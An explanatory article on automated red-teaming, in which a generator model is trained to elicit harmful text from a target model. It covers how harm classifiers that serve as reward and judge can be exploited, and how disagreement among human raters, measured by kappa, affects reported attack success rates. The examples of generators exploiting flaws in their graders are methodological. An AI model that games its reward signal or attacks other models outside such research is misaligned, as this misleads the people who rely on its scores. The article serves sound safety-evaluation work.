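# Training red-team generators on harm classifiers whose human raters disagree

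## How a harm classifier trains and scores a red-team generator

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it produce harmful text, so that its developers find the failures before its users do. Human testers can do this, but they are slow and costly, and since 2022 researchers have also trained one language model to attack another. The attacking model is the *red-team generator* and the model under attack is the *target model*. A generator can write hundreds of thousands of prompts, too many for people to read all the answers, so a third model, the *harm classifier*, scores each answer as harmful or not. The classifier is often used twice. During training, its score is the *reward*, the number the generator is trained to increase. Afterwards, the same classifier or a similar one serves as the *judge*, and the share of attacks it counts as successful is the *measured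 attack success rate*.

Human raters labelled example outputs as harmful or harmless, and the classifier learned to reproduce their labels. Raters often disagree about what is harmful, so the rate of harmful outputs that a red-teaming study reports depends on judgments that other raters might have made differently.

### The loop and its objective

Training repeats four steps, which Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out in this order:

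1. The generator writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. The harm classifier reads the prompt and the answer and returns the probability that the answer is harmful, a number between 0 and 1.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring prompts become more likely and low-scoring prompts less likely.

The generator's only information about harm is the number from step 3. In symbols, and close to the form that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give, the objective is:

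maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the generator, a probability distribution over prompts, x is a prompt drawn from it, and y is the target model's answer. The classifier's score for that answer is r(x, y), and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The starting model π₀ is the generator before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far the generator has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over the prompts the generator now writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each prompt has become. The constant β multiplies this divergence to give the penalty for drift. If every prompt the generator now writes has become a hundred times more likely, the divergence is the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.46, nearly half of the highest score the classifier can give.

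The penalty has two purposes. It keeps the prompts close to ordinary language, where pure score-chasing could end in gibberish, and it discourages the generator from settling on one winning prompt. Yun and colleagues also write out the generator that would solve the objective exactly:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( r̄(x) / β )

where r̄(x) is the average score of the target's answers to x. With β = 0.1, a prompt whose answers always score 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over a prompt whose answers always score 0. A mistaken score enters the exponent in exactly the same way as a correct one.

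### From rater to reported rate

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They fine-tuned a classifier of 1.4 billion parameters on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset built from crowdworkers' attempts to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. The dataset holds about 79,000 utterances with safety labels, 40% of them "offensive", according to the *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025). Perez and colleagues used the classifier's score as the reward for training a generator, then reported the share of a chatbot's replies that the same classifier classified as offensive.

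Before training, when the generator had only a one-line instruction, 3.7% of its questions drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised that to 13.9% under the strongest penalty tested and 42.3% under the weakest. Under the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word, so the higher rate came largely from one successful pattern.

Errors can enter at each step of training and scoring. The classifier matched the dataset's labels on 84.5% of utterances, so its error rate was about four times the 3.7% it was used to measure. This comparison is rough, because error rates on one kind of text may not carry over to another, but it is enough reason not to treat the 3.7% as a count of harmful replies. The classifier also learned an unintended pattern from the order of turns. The human provocateur always spoke first in the training dialogues, so odd-numbered turns were 3.5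 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier became more likely to flag an opening turn because of its position. Perez and colleagues noticed the problem when it flagged the generator's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. They added a greeting before each question to move it to an even-numbered turn, and the flags fell by the same factor.

Later classifiers came with more explicit standards. For *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses against a written list of six kinds of harm. Meta then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three quarters of that data and released it. Anyone who uses Llama Guard as a reward also adopts Meta's list and the red team's interpretation of it.

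### What serves as reward and judge

Later research concentrated on the generator's tendency to repeat itself. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, pointed out that a generator can keep earning full reward from a few prompts it has already found, because the objective gives no extra reward for new ones. They added a bonus for randomness and two rewards for novelty, one for wording and one for meaning, each based on a comparison with all earlier prompts. Lee and colleagues instead trained the generator to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. Their plain reinforcement learning baseline reached a measured rate of 98% on one target with almost identical prompts, but the same prompts scored zero on nine of ten other models.

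None of this changed what did the scoring. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) changed it in part by giving each attack its own goal. Half of the reward for eliciting unsafe text came from the Moderation API, OpenAI's general harm classifier, and half came from a language model answering a yes-or-no question about whether the reply met that goal. The Moderation API was still used to judge whether attacks succeeded. A baseline trained on the API alone succeeded 96% of the time when scored by the API and 0% of the time when scored by the goal-specific questions. The 0% does not show that the replies were harmless, because the baseline was never rewarded for pursuing the goals. But a success rate depends on both the generator and the judge, so it means little unless the judge is specified.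 Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that when graders are used for both training and evaluation, the generator may score well by finding weaknesses in the grader, as generators have done with classifiers.

Work from 2025 and 2026 is more varied. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still uses trained safety classifiers for the reward, but its attacker and defender learn together. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses GPT-4.1, a general language model, to grade each answer against a written rubric. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) uses a large model to write a rubric for each goal. For goals held out of training, it judges success with the fixed detectors of garak, an open-source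 tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities.

| Study | Reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | The same classifier |
| Hong and colleagues | Hate-speech classifier, plus novelty | The same classifier |
| Lee and colleagues | Hate-speech classifier or Llama Guard | The same classifier |
| Beutel and colleagues (unsafe text) | Moderation API and goal-specific questions | Moderation API |
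| Yun and colleagues | Llama Guard 2 | The same classifier |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with a rubric | HarmBench classifier |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, or the target itself, with generated rubrics | Larger Qwen3 model with the same rubrics; garak detectors for held-out goals |

Using a separate judge is an improvement, but the judge may measure something different from the reward. The Microsoft rubric can give a high score to an answer that is on topic and detailed even if it is not harmful. The HarmBench classifier checks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. When the two disagree, the generator may have exploited a flaw in its reward, or the two may define success differently.

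Most red-teaming studies do not define harm themselves. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers gathered in June 2025. Of these, 51% used classifiers, 46% used language-model judges, 18% matched refusal phrases and 17% used human annotation, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

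### Counting a classifier's errors

Without a stated criterion, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues, one cannot meaningfully discuss a judge's accuracy at all. Checking a classifier therefore takes a *reference standard*, a procedure whose verdict counts as correct. Usually this is a panel of raters with a written definition. The share of attacks that succeed by the reference standard is the *true success rate*. Take 100 outputs, invented for illustration:

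| | Harmful by the reference standard | Harmless by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Classifier passes | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, 20 of them truly harmful, and the classifier flags 16 of the harmful outputs and 8 of the harmless ones. *Prevalence*, the share of outputs that are truly harmful, is 20%. *Sensitivity*, the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags, is 16 of 20, or 0.80. The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless outputs that it flags, is 8 of 80, or 0.10. *Youden's J* is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, or 0.70. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags outputs at random, whatever share it flags. *Precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, is 16 of 24, or 0.67. If each output comes from one attack, the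 true success rate is 20% and the measured rate is 24%.

The same arithmetic works on real evaluators. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on the same 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had labelled 48 as successful attacks. The counts they report for four of the eight give these values:

| Evaluator | Successes missed (of 48) | Wrongly flagged (of 992) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Youden's J |
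|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.020 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.027 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.006 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Llama Guard 3 scores best on J, but nearly a third of the successes it counted were not successes according to the human labels. Fewer than 5% of the responses were harmful, so even a 2% false positive rate produced 20 false alarms alongside 45 correct flags.

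The errors also clustered by type of request. Of the 16 successful attacks on Llama-3 that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation. Most of the Moderation API's false alarms on Llama-3 were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs and weapons. Of the two models tested, Llama-2 looked more vulnerable than Llama-3 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), though the gap was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama-2 looked less vulnerable under the Moderation API (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%, with no significant difference.

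All these figures are measured against labels that one person, the study's first author, assigned and that are taken as correct. Wan and colleagues say that other annotators could have labelled some responses differently.

### Measuring agreement between raters

How much two raters agree is harder to express than it looks, because two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs and each calls half of them harmful:

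| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater A: harmless | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had flagged half the outputs at random, both would have said "harmful" on a quarter of them and "harmless" on another quarter, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

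kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The example uses an even split for simplicity, but kappa changes with prevalence, sometimes drastically.

In practice, kappa for harm labels can be lower than 0.60. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a safety classifier and its test set of 1,725 prompt–response pairs, each labelled by three people. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.72 for whether the response was a refusal and 0.50 for whether it was harmful. In a balanced set like the one above, 0.50 would mean that two raters disagreed on one output in four. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard as one of their reward classifiers.

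A generator trained on a harm classifier receives a definite score for every answer, even when the human raters would have disagreed about it. What does the generator learn to write when raters disagree, and what does its reported success rate then measure?

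## Designing the rating study: lessons from psychiatric diagnosis

WildGuard reports a kappa of 0.50 for harmful responses, but different raters, texts or instructions could have produced a different kappa under the same definition of harm. Psychiatrists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they too usually have no laboratory test to settle disagreements about a label. A clinician interviews the patient and compares what the patient reports with written criteria to decide on a diagnosis.

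*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that fifty years ago a joint US–UK project found American psychiatrists diagnosing schizophrenia far more often than British ones. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association introduced explicit criteria in DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual, partly to make clinicians' diagnoses more consistent. The association's tests of later editions show how much a reliability figure depends on the study's design.

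### Two clinicians, two interviews

The association tested its draft criteria for the fifth edition, DSM-5, at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada between 2010 and 2012. Clarke and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*. The trials assigned each patient two randomly chosen clinicians who had not met the patient before and did not know each other's diagnosis. The interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, so that few patients would recover or fall ill in between. Clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of criteria. They had only about four hours of formal training, because the trials aimed to measure how well ordinary clinicians would agree once the manual was in use. The 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of the patients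 came back for the second interview.

The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass kappa*, a version of kappa for raters who are interchangeable. It has a convenient interpretation. If P is the prevalence of a diagnosis and κ its kappa, then:

chance of a second diagnosis after a first = κ + P(1 − κ)

chance of a second diagnosis without a first = P(1 − κ)

Kappa is the chance that a second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first did, minus the chance that the second makes it when the first did not. At the Houston site, major depression had a prevalence of 0.36 and a kappa of 0.25. The second clinician therefore had a 52% chance of diagnosing depression if the first had, and a 27% chance if the first had not. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at the same site, kappa was 0.69 and the chances were 82% and 13%.

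Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report kappas for 23 diagnoses. They rated five "very good" (0.60–0.79), nine "good" (0.40–0.59), six "questionable" (0.20–0.39) and three "unacceptable" (below 0.20). A selection of the adult results:

| Diagnosis | Sites | Pooled kappa (95% confidence interval) | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
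| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 2 | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 2 | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 2 | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 2 | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depression | 4 | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 1 | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | one site only |
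| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 2 | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | −0.04 to 0.19 |

The association had substantially revised or dropped the three "unacceptable" diagnoses by the time the results came out, according to Psychiatric News (2012). The low kappa for depression was more awkward, because depression is among the most common diagnoses in psychiatry and new wording could not explain the result. Its criteria had not changed since the previous edition.

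Regier and colleagues point instead to patients who have several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety in the same patient, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They then agree only on PTSD. Harm categories overlap in the same way. A racist threat is both hateful and violent, and if one rater marks both categories while another marks only the main one, kappa for the secondary category falls even though both consider the text harmful.

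The differences between sites matter as much as the averages. Using the same criteria for bipolar I disorder, clinicians at the Mayo Clinic reached a kappa of 0.73 and clinicians in San Antonio reached 0.27, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Both the clinicians and the patients differed between sites, so the trials cannot show which was responsible. But they do show that kappa depends on more than the written definition, so a team that adopts another group's harm definition cannot assume its own raters will agree as well as that group's did.

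### Rating a recording instead

When two clinicians interview a patient separately, they may ask different questions, get different answers, and interpret similar answers differently. If the second clinician instead rates a recording of the first interview, only their interpretations can differ.

Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues (2015) compared the two designs in *Method Matters*, in the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*. All their patients had the same structured interview, in which the clinician works through set questions. Mean kappa was 0.80 for the 49 patients whose second clinician rated an audio recording, and 0.47 for the 218 patients whose second clinician conducted a new interview. Patients' own reports of their symptoms stayed stable between interviews, and changes in those reports were not associated with changes in diagnosis. Most of the extra disagreement therefore probably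 came from the interviewing rather than from changes in the patients' condition.

This helps explain why the DSM-5 figures looked so poor beside earlier ones. Regier and colleagues note that in the DSM-III trials, a third of the patients had only one interview, which two clinicians rated. Many of the DSM-IV trials used videotapes, carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. Reliability studies in sleep medicine have also used both separate evaluations and shared recordings, according to *A Systematic Review of Sleep–Wake Disorder Diagnostic Criteria Reliability Studies*.

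Separate interviews do not always produce low kappas. Xie and colleagues (2026) pooled 46 studies of structured interviews, with 8,146 participants, in *JAMA Network Open*. The overall kappa between a first and a second interview was 0.69, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026). Averages for mental disorders ranged from 0.55 for psychoses other than mood disorders to 0.74 for bipolar disorder, and those for substance use disorders from 0.59 for hallucinogens to 0.81 for opioids. The senior author, Laura Duncan, suggested that structured interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience and interpretation. The same may be true of harm labels, since raters probably agree more easily on "does the answer name a dose?" than on "is the answer dangerous?".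 The overall 0.69 needs some care because it averages studies with very different results. About 93% of the variation between the estimates was beyond what sampling error would produce.

A fixed record doesn't guarantee agreement either. Boberg and colleagues sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor read one or two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30. Two doctors who read the same case agreed 54.9% of the time, against 13.1% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for many raters and missing ratings, was therefore (0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131) = 0.48. Nobody told the doctors to work through the criteria one by one, and a stricter procedure might have raised the figure.

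The average also obscures the difference between two kinds of case. For a textbook description of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors gave the reference diagnosis, which senior psychiatrists had agreed on beforehand. For one schizophrenia case, 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and only 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors fixed on the conspicuous obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones. This is *structured disagreement*, in which the doctors differed because they applied different standards to the same facts rather than because some of them made mistakes.

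### How much agreement is enough

Before the DSM-5 results appeared, Helena Chmura Kraemer and colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that nobody should expect psychiatric diagnoses to be more reliable than other medical diagnoses. They considered a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable, and said anything above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous". Their comparisons included studies in which two doctors separately examined the same patient. Kappas in these studies were 0.36 to 0.60 for anaemia judged from the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for children's skin infections and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

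In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to the same journal, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) called this "taking a step backward". Psychiatric researchers had long treated kappas below 0.4 as poor. The skin-infection researchers had described their own agreement as poor, so their study was an odd choice of standard. In the DSM-III trials, which Spitzer and Williams had conducted, the overall kappa for the main group of disorders was 0.66 among patients who had two separate interviews. A commentary in Psychiatric Times went further and said that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 meant going back to the days before DSM-III.

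The 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials chose which patients to evaluate, and the organisers did not check that the two clinicians worked independently. Both would tend to raise kappa. Many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and nobody calculated confidence intervals. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the 0.66 that clinicians in ordinary practice can reach at least 0.6. Xie and colleagues found about as high an average decades later, but they used structured interviews, so their result does not show that clinicians can do as well with their usual interviews.

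The names for ranges of kappa are little help in judging agreement. A kappa of 0.50 is "good" by the DSM-5 standard but "poor" by the convention that Boberg and colleagues used, which applies that term to everything below 0.67. The rate at which a second rater would disagree with a label is more useful. At WildGuard's kappa of 0.50, that would be one label in four if half of the labels were "harmful".

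How reliable a label needs to be depends on how it will be used. In *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, Freedman and colleagues (2013) concede that a single interview may not give a reliable diagnosis of depression, and they recommend examining patients again as the illness develops. A clinician can revise a diagnosis at the next appointment, but a harm label usually stays in the training data as first recorded. This is a reason to require higher reliability from harm labels, or at least to collect several for each example before relying on them.

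### One transcript or a fresh answer

Two raters who read the same transcript are like two clinicians who review the same recorded interview. They can differ only in how they interpret it. Sending the same prompt to the target model again is like interviewing the patient a second time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the new answer may differ.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half the prompts in a set draw a harmful answer 80% of the time, the other half do so 20% of the time, and two raters never make a mistake. If both raters read the same answer, they always agree and kappa is 1. If each reads a fresh answer to the same prompt, they give the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Half of all answers are harmful, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. If each rater independently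 mislabels one answer in ten, kappa falls to 0.64 on shared answers and 0.23 on fresh ones.

The analogy with psychiatric diagnosis fails here. A patient who gets two different diagnoses within a fortnight has probably not changed much, so at least one diagnosis is suspect. But when a target model gives one harmful and one harmless answer, both labels can be correct because the answers differ. The 0.36 measures how well one answer predicts another, so it is not a criticism of the raters. That predictability matters for claims about prompts, such as "this attack works on this model". A harm classifier scores one answer at a time, so shared transcripts are the right design for training one.

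A team that rates shared transcripts should report high agreement as evidence that raters interpret the same text alike, not as evidence that a second run of the same attacks would produce the same number of successes.

### When raters agree on the wrong thing

Reliability is consistency between measurements, and validity is whether they measure what they are supposed to. Regier and colleagues argue that a diagnosis cannot be valid without being reliable, since patients whom clinicians cannot consistently identify are unlikely to share a cause or respond to the same treatment. But a diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. Doctors can agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, for example, even though fever does not identify a disease.

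Harm labels can easily be reliable without measuring harm. If raters are told to flag every answer that mentions a bomb, kappa will be close to 1, but they will flag refusals along with bomb-making instructions. OpenAI's Moderation API had a similar problem in tests by Wan and colleagues, where most of its false positives on Llama-3 were refusals. A classifier trained on the bomb labels would reproduce them accurately, so a generator could earn reward by getting the target to mention bombs while refusing to help.

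Psychiatrists check whether a diagnosis is valid using evidence from outside the interview, such as whether patients who share it have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatments, have relatives with the disorder or share laboratory findings. Some kinds of harm allow similar checks. For example, a chemist can judge whether a set of instructions would work, whatever the raters thought of it. For insults and stereotypes, there may be nothing to check except how people react and what the written policy forbids. In that case, choosing whose reactions count is part of defining the harm.

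Even good evidence of validity may not yield a sharp boundary. *Response to Barglow Letter* acknowledges that psychiatrists have failed to find "zones of rarity" between diagnoses, which are gaps in the range of symptoms where few patients fall. If harmful and harmless text also shade into each other, raters will still disagree about some items near the boundary however much training they receive, and a study that reports no such disagreement has probably left out the borderline items.

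### Setting up a harm-rating study

A team should measure agreement among the people who will label the training data, with the same preparation they will have for labeling. If the people who wrote a harm policy rate the test items themselves, their kappa will probably be too high, because they share an understanding that the written policy may not convey. Senior raters also need a clear standard. In the study by Boberg and colleagues, alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, and neither that difference nor the effect of years of experience was significant. Pairing raters at random, as in the DSM-5 trials, makes the result apply to the whole pool and not just to two people who happen to think alike.

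Raters should read the same text the classifier receives. If its input includes both the prompt and the answer, raters should read both, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply. They should not see each other's labels or an existing classifier's score. Similarly, the clinicians in the field trials did not know which diagnosis a patient had been enrolled for. The instructions should also specify whether raters tick every category that applies or only the main one.

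Sampling is harder, because harmful outputs are often rare. Clarke and colleagues calculated that for a diagnosis with 5% prevalence, a simple random sample would need 560 patients, 28 of them with the diagnosis, to bring the standard error of kappa below 0.1. They used *stratified sampling* instead. They sorted patients into groups, or strata, by existing diagnosis or symptoms, aimed for about 50 from each, and then weighted each stratum by its share of the clinic's patients. A red-teaming team could form strata from the score of a preliminary classifier. The weighted kappa is:

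κ = 1 − D / (2P(1 − P))

where D is the weighted share of items on which two raters disagree and P is the weighted share of "harmful" labels.

Suppose the preliminary classifier flags 10% of outputs, and two raters both label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. Among the flagged outputs, both raters say "harmful" for 30, they disagree on 10, and both say "harmless" for 10. Among the unflagged, they disagree on 2 and both say "harmless" for 48. Then D = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.056, and P = 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.088, which gives a kappa of 0.65. Without the weights, kappa would be 0.74. The two unflagged disagreements account for nearly two thirds of D, so extra ratings would be more useful here on unflagged outputs, even though both raters call most of them harmless.

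The number of raters per item depends on the purpose. For estimating kappa, two raters on many items are usually more informative than ten raters on a few. For producing good labels, more raters help, and the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, predicts how much reliability improves. If one rating has reliability κ, the average of k ratings has reliability kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ), which is the expected correlation between the averages of two such panels. Starting from 0.50, three raters give 0.75 and five give 0.83. Starting from the 0.28 of major depression, five raters give only 0.66. A reliable average can still be wrong, since hundreds more doctors from the same population would probably still have favoured obsessive–compulsive disorder in the schizophrenia case above.

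Finally, each harm category needs its own kappa and confidence interval, since overall agreement can be acceptable even when raters barely agree on one category. The intervals will often be wide. If two raters label 100 items in a category and each calls half of them harmful, a kappa of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.67, which spans "questionable" to "very good" on the DSM-5 scale.

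For rare categories, kappa can be less reliable than its interval suggests. At two sites in the field trials, only seven patients from the self-injury stratum completed both interviews. One site had a kappa of 0.77, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.99. The other had −0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to −0.01. At a prevalence of 3%, kappa is −0.03 when the two clinicians never both make the diagnosis. The researchers calculated their intervals by *bootstrapping*, or recomputing kappa on many random resamples of the same patients, and no resample can contain a shared diagnosis that the original data lack. So the second interval was narrow because it was based on so little information. For categories with so few cases, a team does better to publish the raw counts and say that it could not estimate kappa.

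## Reading kappa when harmful outputs are rare or common

Rating more outputs narrows the interval around kappa, but kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are harmful. Two teams whose raters judge equally well can report kappas of 0.64 and 0.07 because one team rated a balanced test set and the other rated answers that were almost all harmless. Red-teaming data can be mostly harmless or mostly harmful, since few attacks succeed before training starts and nearly all of them may succeed by the end.

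### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate both with invented tables in which two raters sort 100 items into "yes" and "no". If "yes" means "harmful", four of their tables read:

| Labels | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
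|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mostly "harmful" | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| A flags 60, B flags 70 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| A flags 60, B flags 30 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

When raters agree on 85% of outputs, kappa is 0.70 if the labels are balanced and 0.32 if most are "harmful". Raters who flag 85 to 90% of outputs would agree on 78 out of 100 by chance. Agreeing on 85 is therefore only 7 better than chance, out of a possible 22, which gives 0.32. With balanced labels, chance agreement is 50, so the same 85 is 35 better out of a possible 50. Kappa also falls when nearly all the labels are "harmless", because swapping the two labels doesn't change it.

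With 60% agreement, kappa doubles from 0.13 to 0.26 when the raters' flagging rates are further apart, because they would then agree less often by chance. Raters who flag such different shares are plainly not applying the same standard, but the higher kappa is still partly justified. Of the 30 outputs that B flags in the last table, A also flags 25, as one would expect if B simply had a higher threshold for harm. When A flags 60 and B flags 70, the disagreements run in both directions and look much more like noise. A classifier trained on both raters' labels would get contradictory labels for 40% of outputs in either case. Settling on one threshold could remove most of the contradictions when B has the higher threshold, but would remove far fewer when the raters differ in both directions.

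### How prevalence enters kappa

Suppose two raters have the same sensitivity s and false positive rate f, and make their errors independently of each other. If p is the prevalence of harm, each rater flags a share m = ps + (1 − p)f of the outputs. Both flag a harmful output with probability s² and a harmless one with probability f², so:

share that both flag = ps² + (1 − p)f²

share that both would flag by chance = m²

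difference = p(1 − p)(s − f)² = p(1 − p)J²

where J is Youden's J. Because the raters flag equal shares, the number of outputs they both pass exceeds chance by the same amount. Their agreement is therefore 2p(1 − p)J² above chance. Perfect agreement would be 2m(1 − m) above chance, and kappa is the ratio of the two:

kappa = p(1 − p)J² / (m(1 − m))

*Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) derives this result. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a related formula for two raters of unequal skill.

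If two raters each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, J is 0.8. At 50% prevalence, m is 0.5 and kappa is 0.25 × 0.64 / 0.25 = 0.64. At 5% prevalence, m is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and kappa is 0.0475 × 0.64 / (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.25. At 1% prevalence, kappa is 0.07. The raters agree 82% of the time at every prevalence, because their probability of agreeing on any output, harmful or not, is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

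Agreement stays constant here only because the raters are equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs. If each rater flags 70% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, they agree on 74% of outputs when half are harmful and 89% when 5% are harmful. So a team can't avoid the effect of prevalence by comparing raw agreement across datasets instead of kappa.

When harm is rare, most of the reduction in kappa comes from false positives. At 5% prevalence, giving the raters in the example perfect sensitivity would raise kappa only from 0.25 to 0.31. Cutting their false positive rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 0.73. A team that finds a low kappa among mostly harmless outputs should therefore first check which harmless outputs its raters are flagging.

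The formula makes two assumptions that real harm labels may violate. The first is that raters err independently. They often make the same mistakes, which pushes kappa above the predicted value. The second is that harmful and harmless outputs are two distinct kinds. Kraemer considers the case where raters instead divide a continuous quantity in two, as doctors do when they diagnose high blood pressure. If repeated measurements of that quantity have a reliability of 0.70, which researchers usually consider acceptable, kappa for the yes-or-no label is at most 0.49, even with an even split. WildGuard's kappa of 0.50 for harmful responses is close to that limit, so it could come from raters who perceive degrees of harm fairly consistently but lose information when they must answer yes or no.

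### The proposed replacements

Statisticians have proposed several measures that fall less than kappa does when one label is much more common than the other. The simplest is the *prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa*, which fixes chance agreement at one half. It equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information to raw agreement.

Gwet's *AC1* keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If q is the average share of items that the two raters flag:

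AC1 = (observed agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

Gwet assumes that raters guess only on some items and that a guess produces agreement half the time. The share of guesses is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all the labels match. Chance agreement in AC1 is half of that share, or 2q(1 − q). For two raters who flag equal shares of items, chance agreement in kappa is 1 − 2q(1 − q). As harm becomes rare, chance agreement therefore rises towards 1 in kappa and falls towards 0 in AC1.

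Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting two numbers. *Positive agreement* is the share of all "harmful" labels that the other rater matched, and *negative agreement* is the same share for "harmless" labels. In 1,000 outputs at 5% prevalence, the example raters would on average both flag 50, each flag another 90 alone, and both pass 770. Positive agreement is 100 / 280 = 0.36, and negative agreement is 1,540 / 1,720 = 0.90.

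| Prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | Adjusted kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
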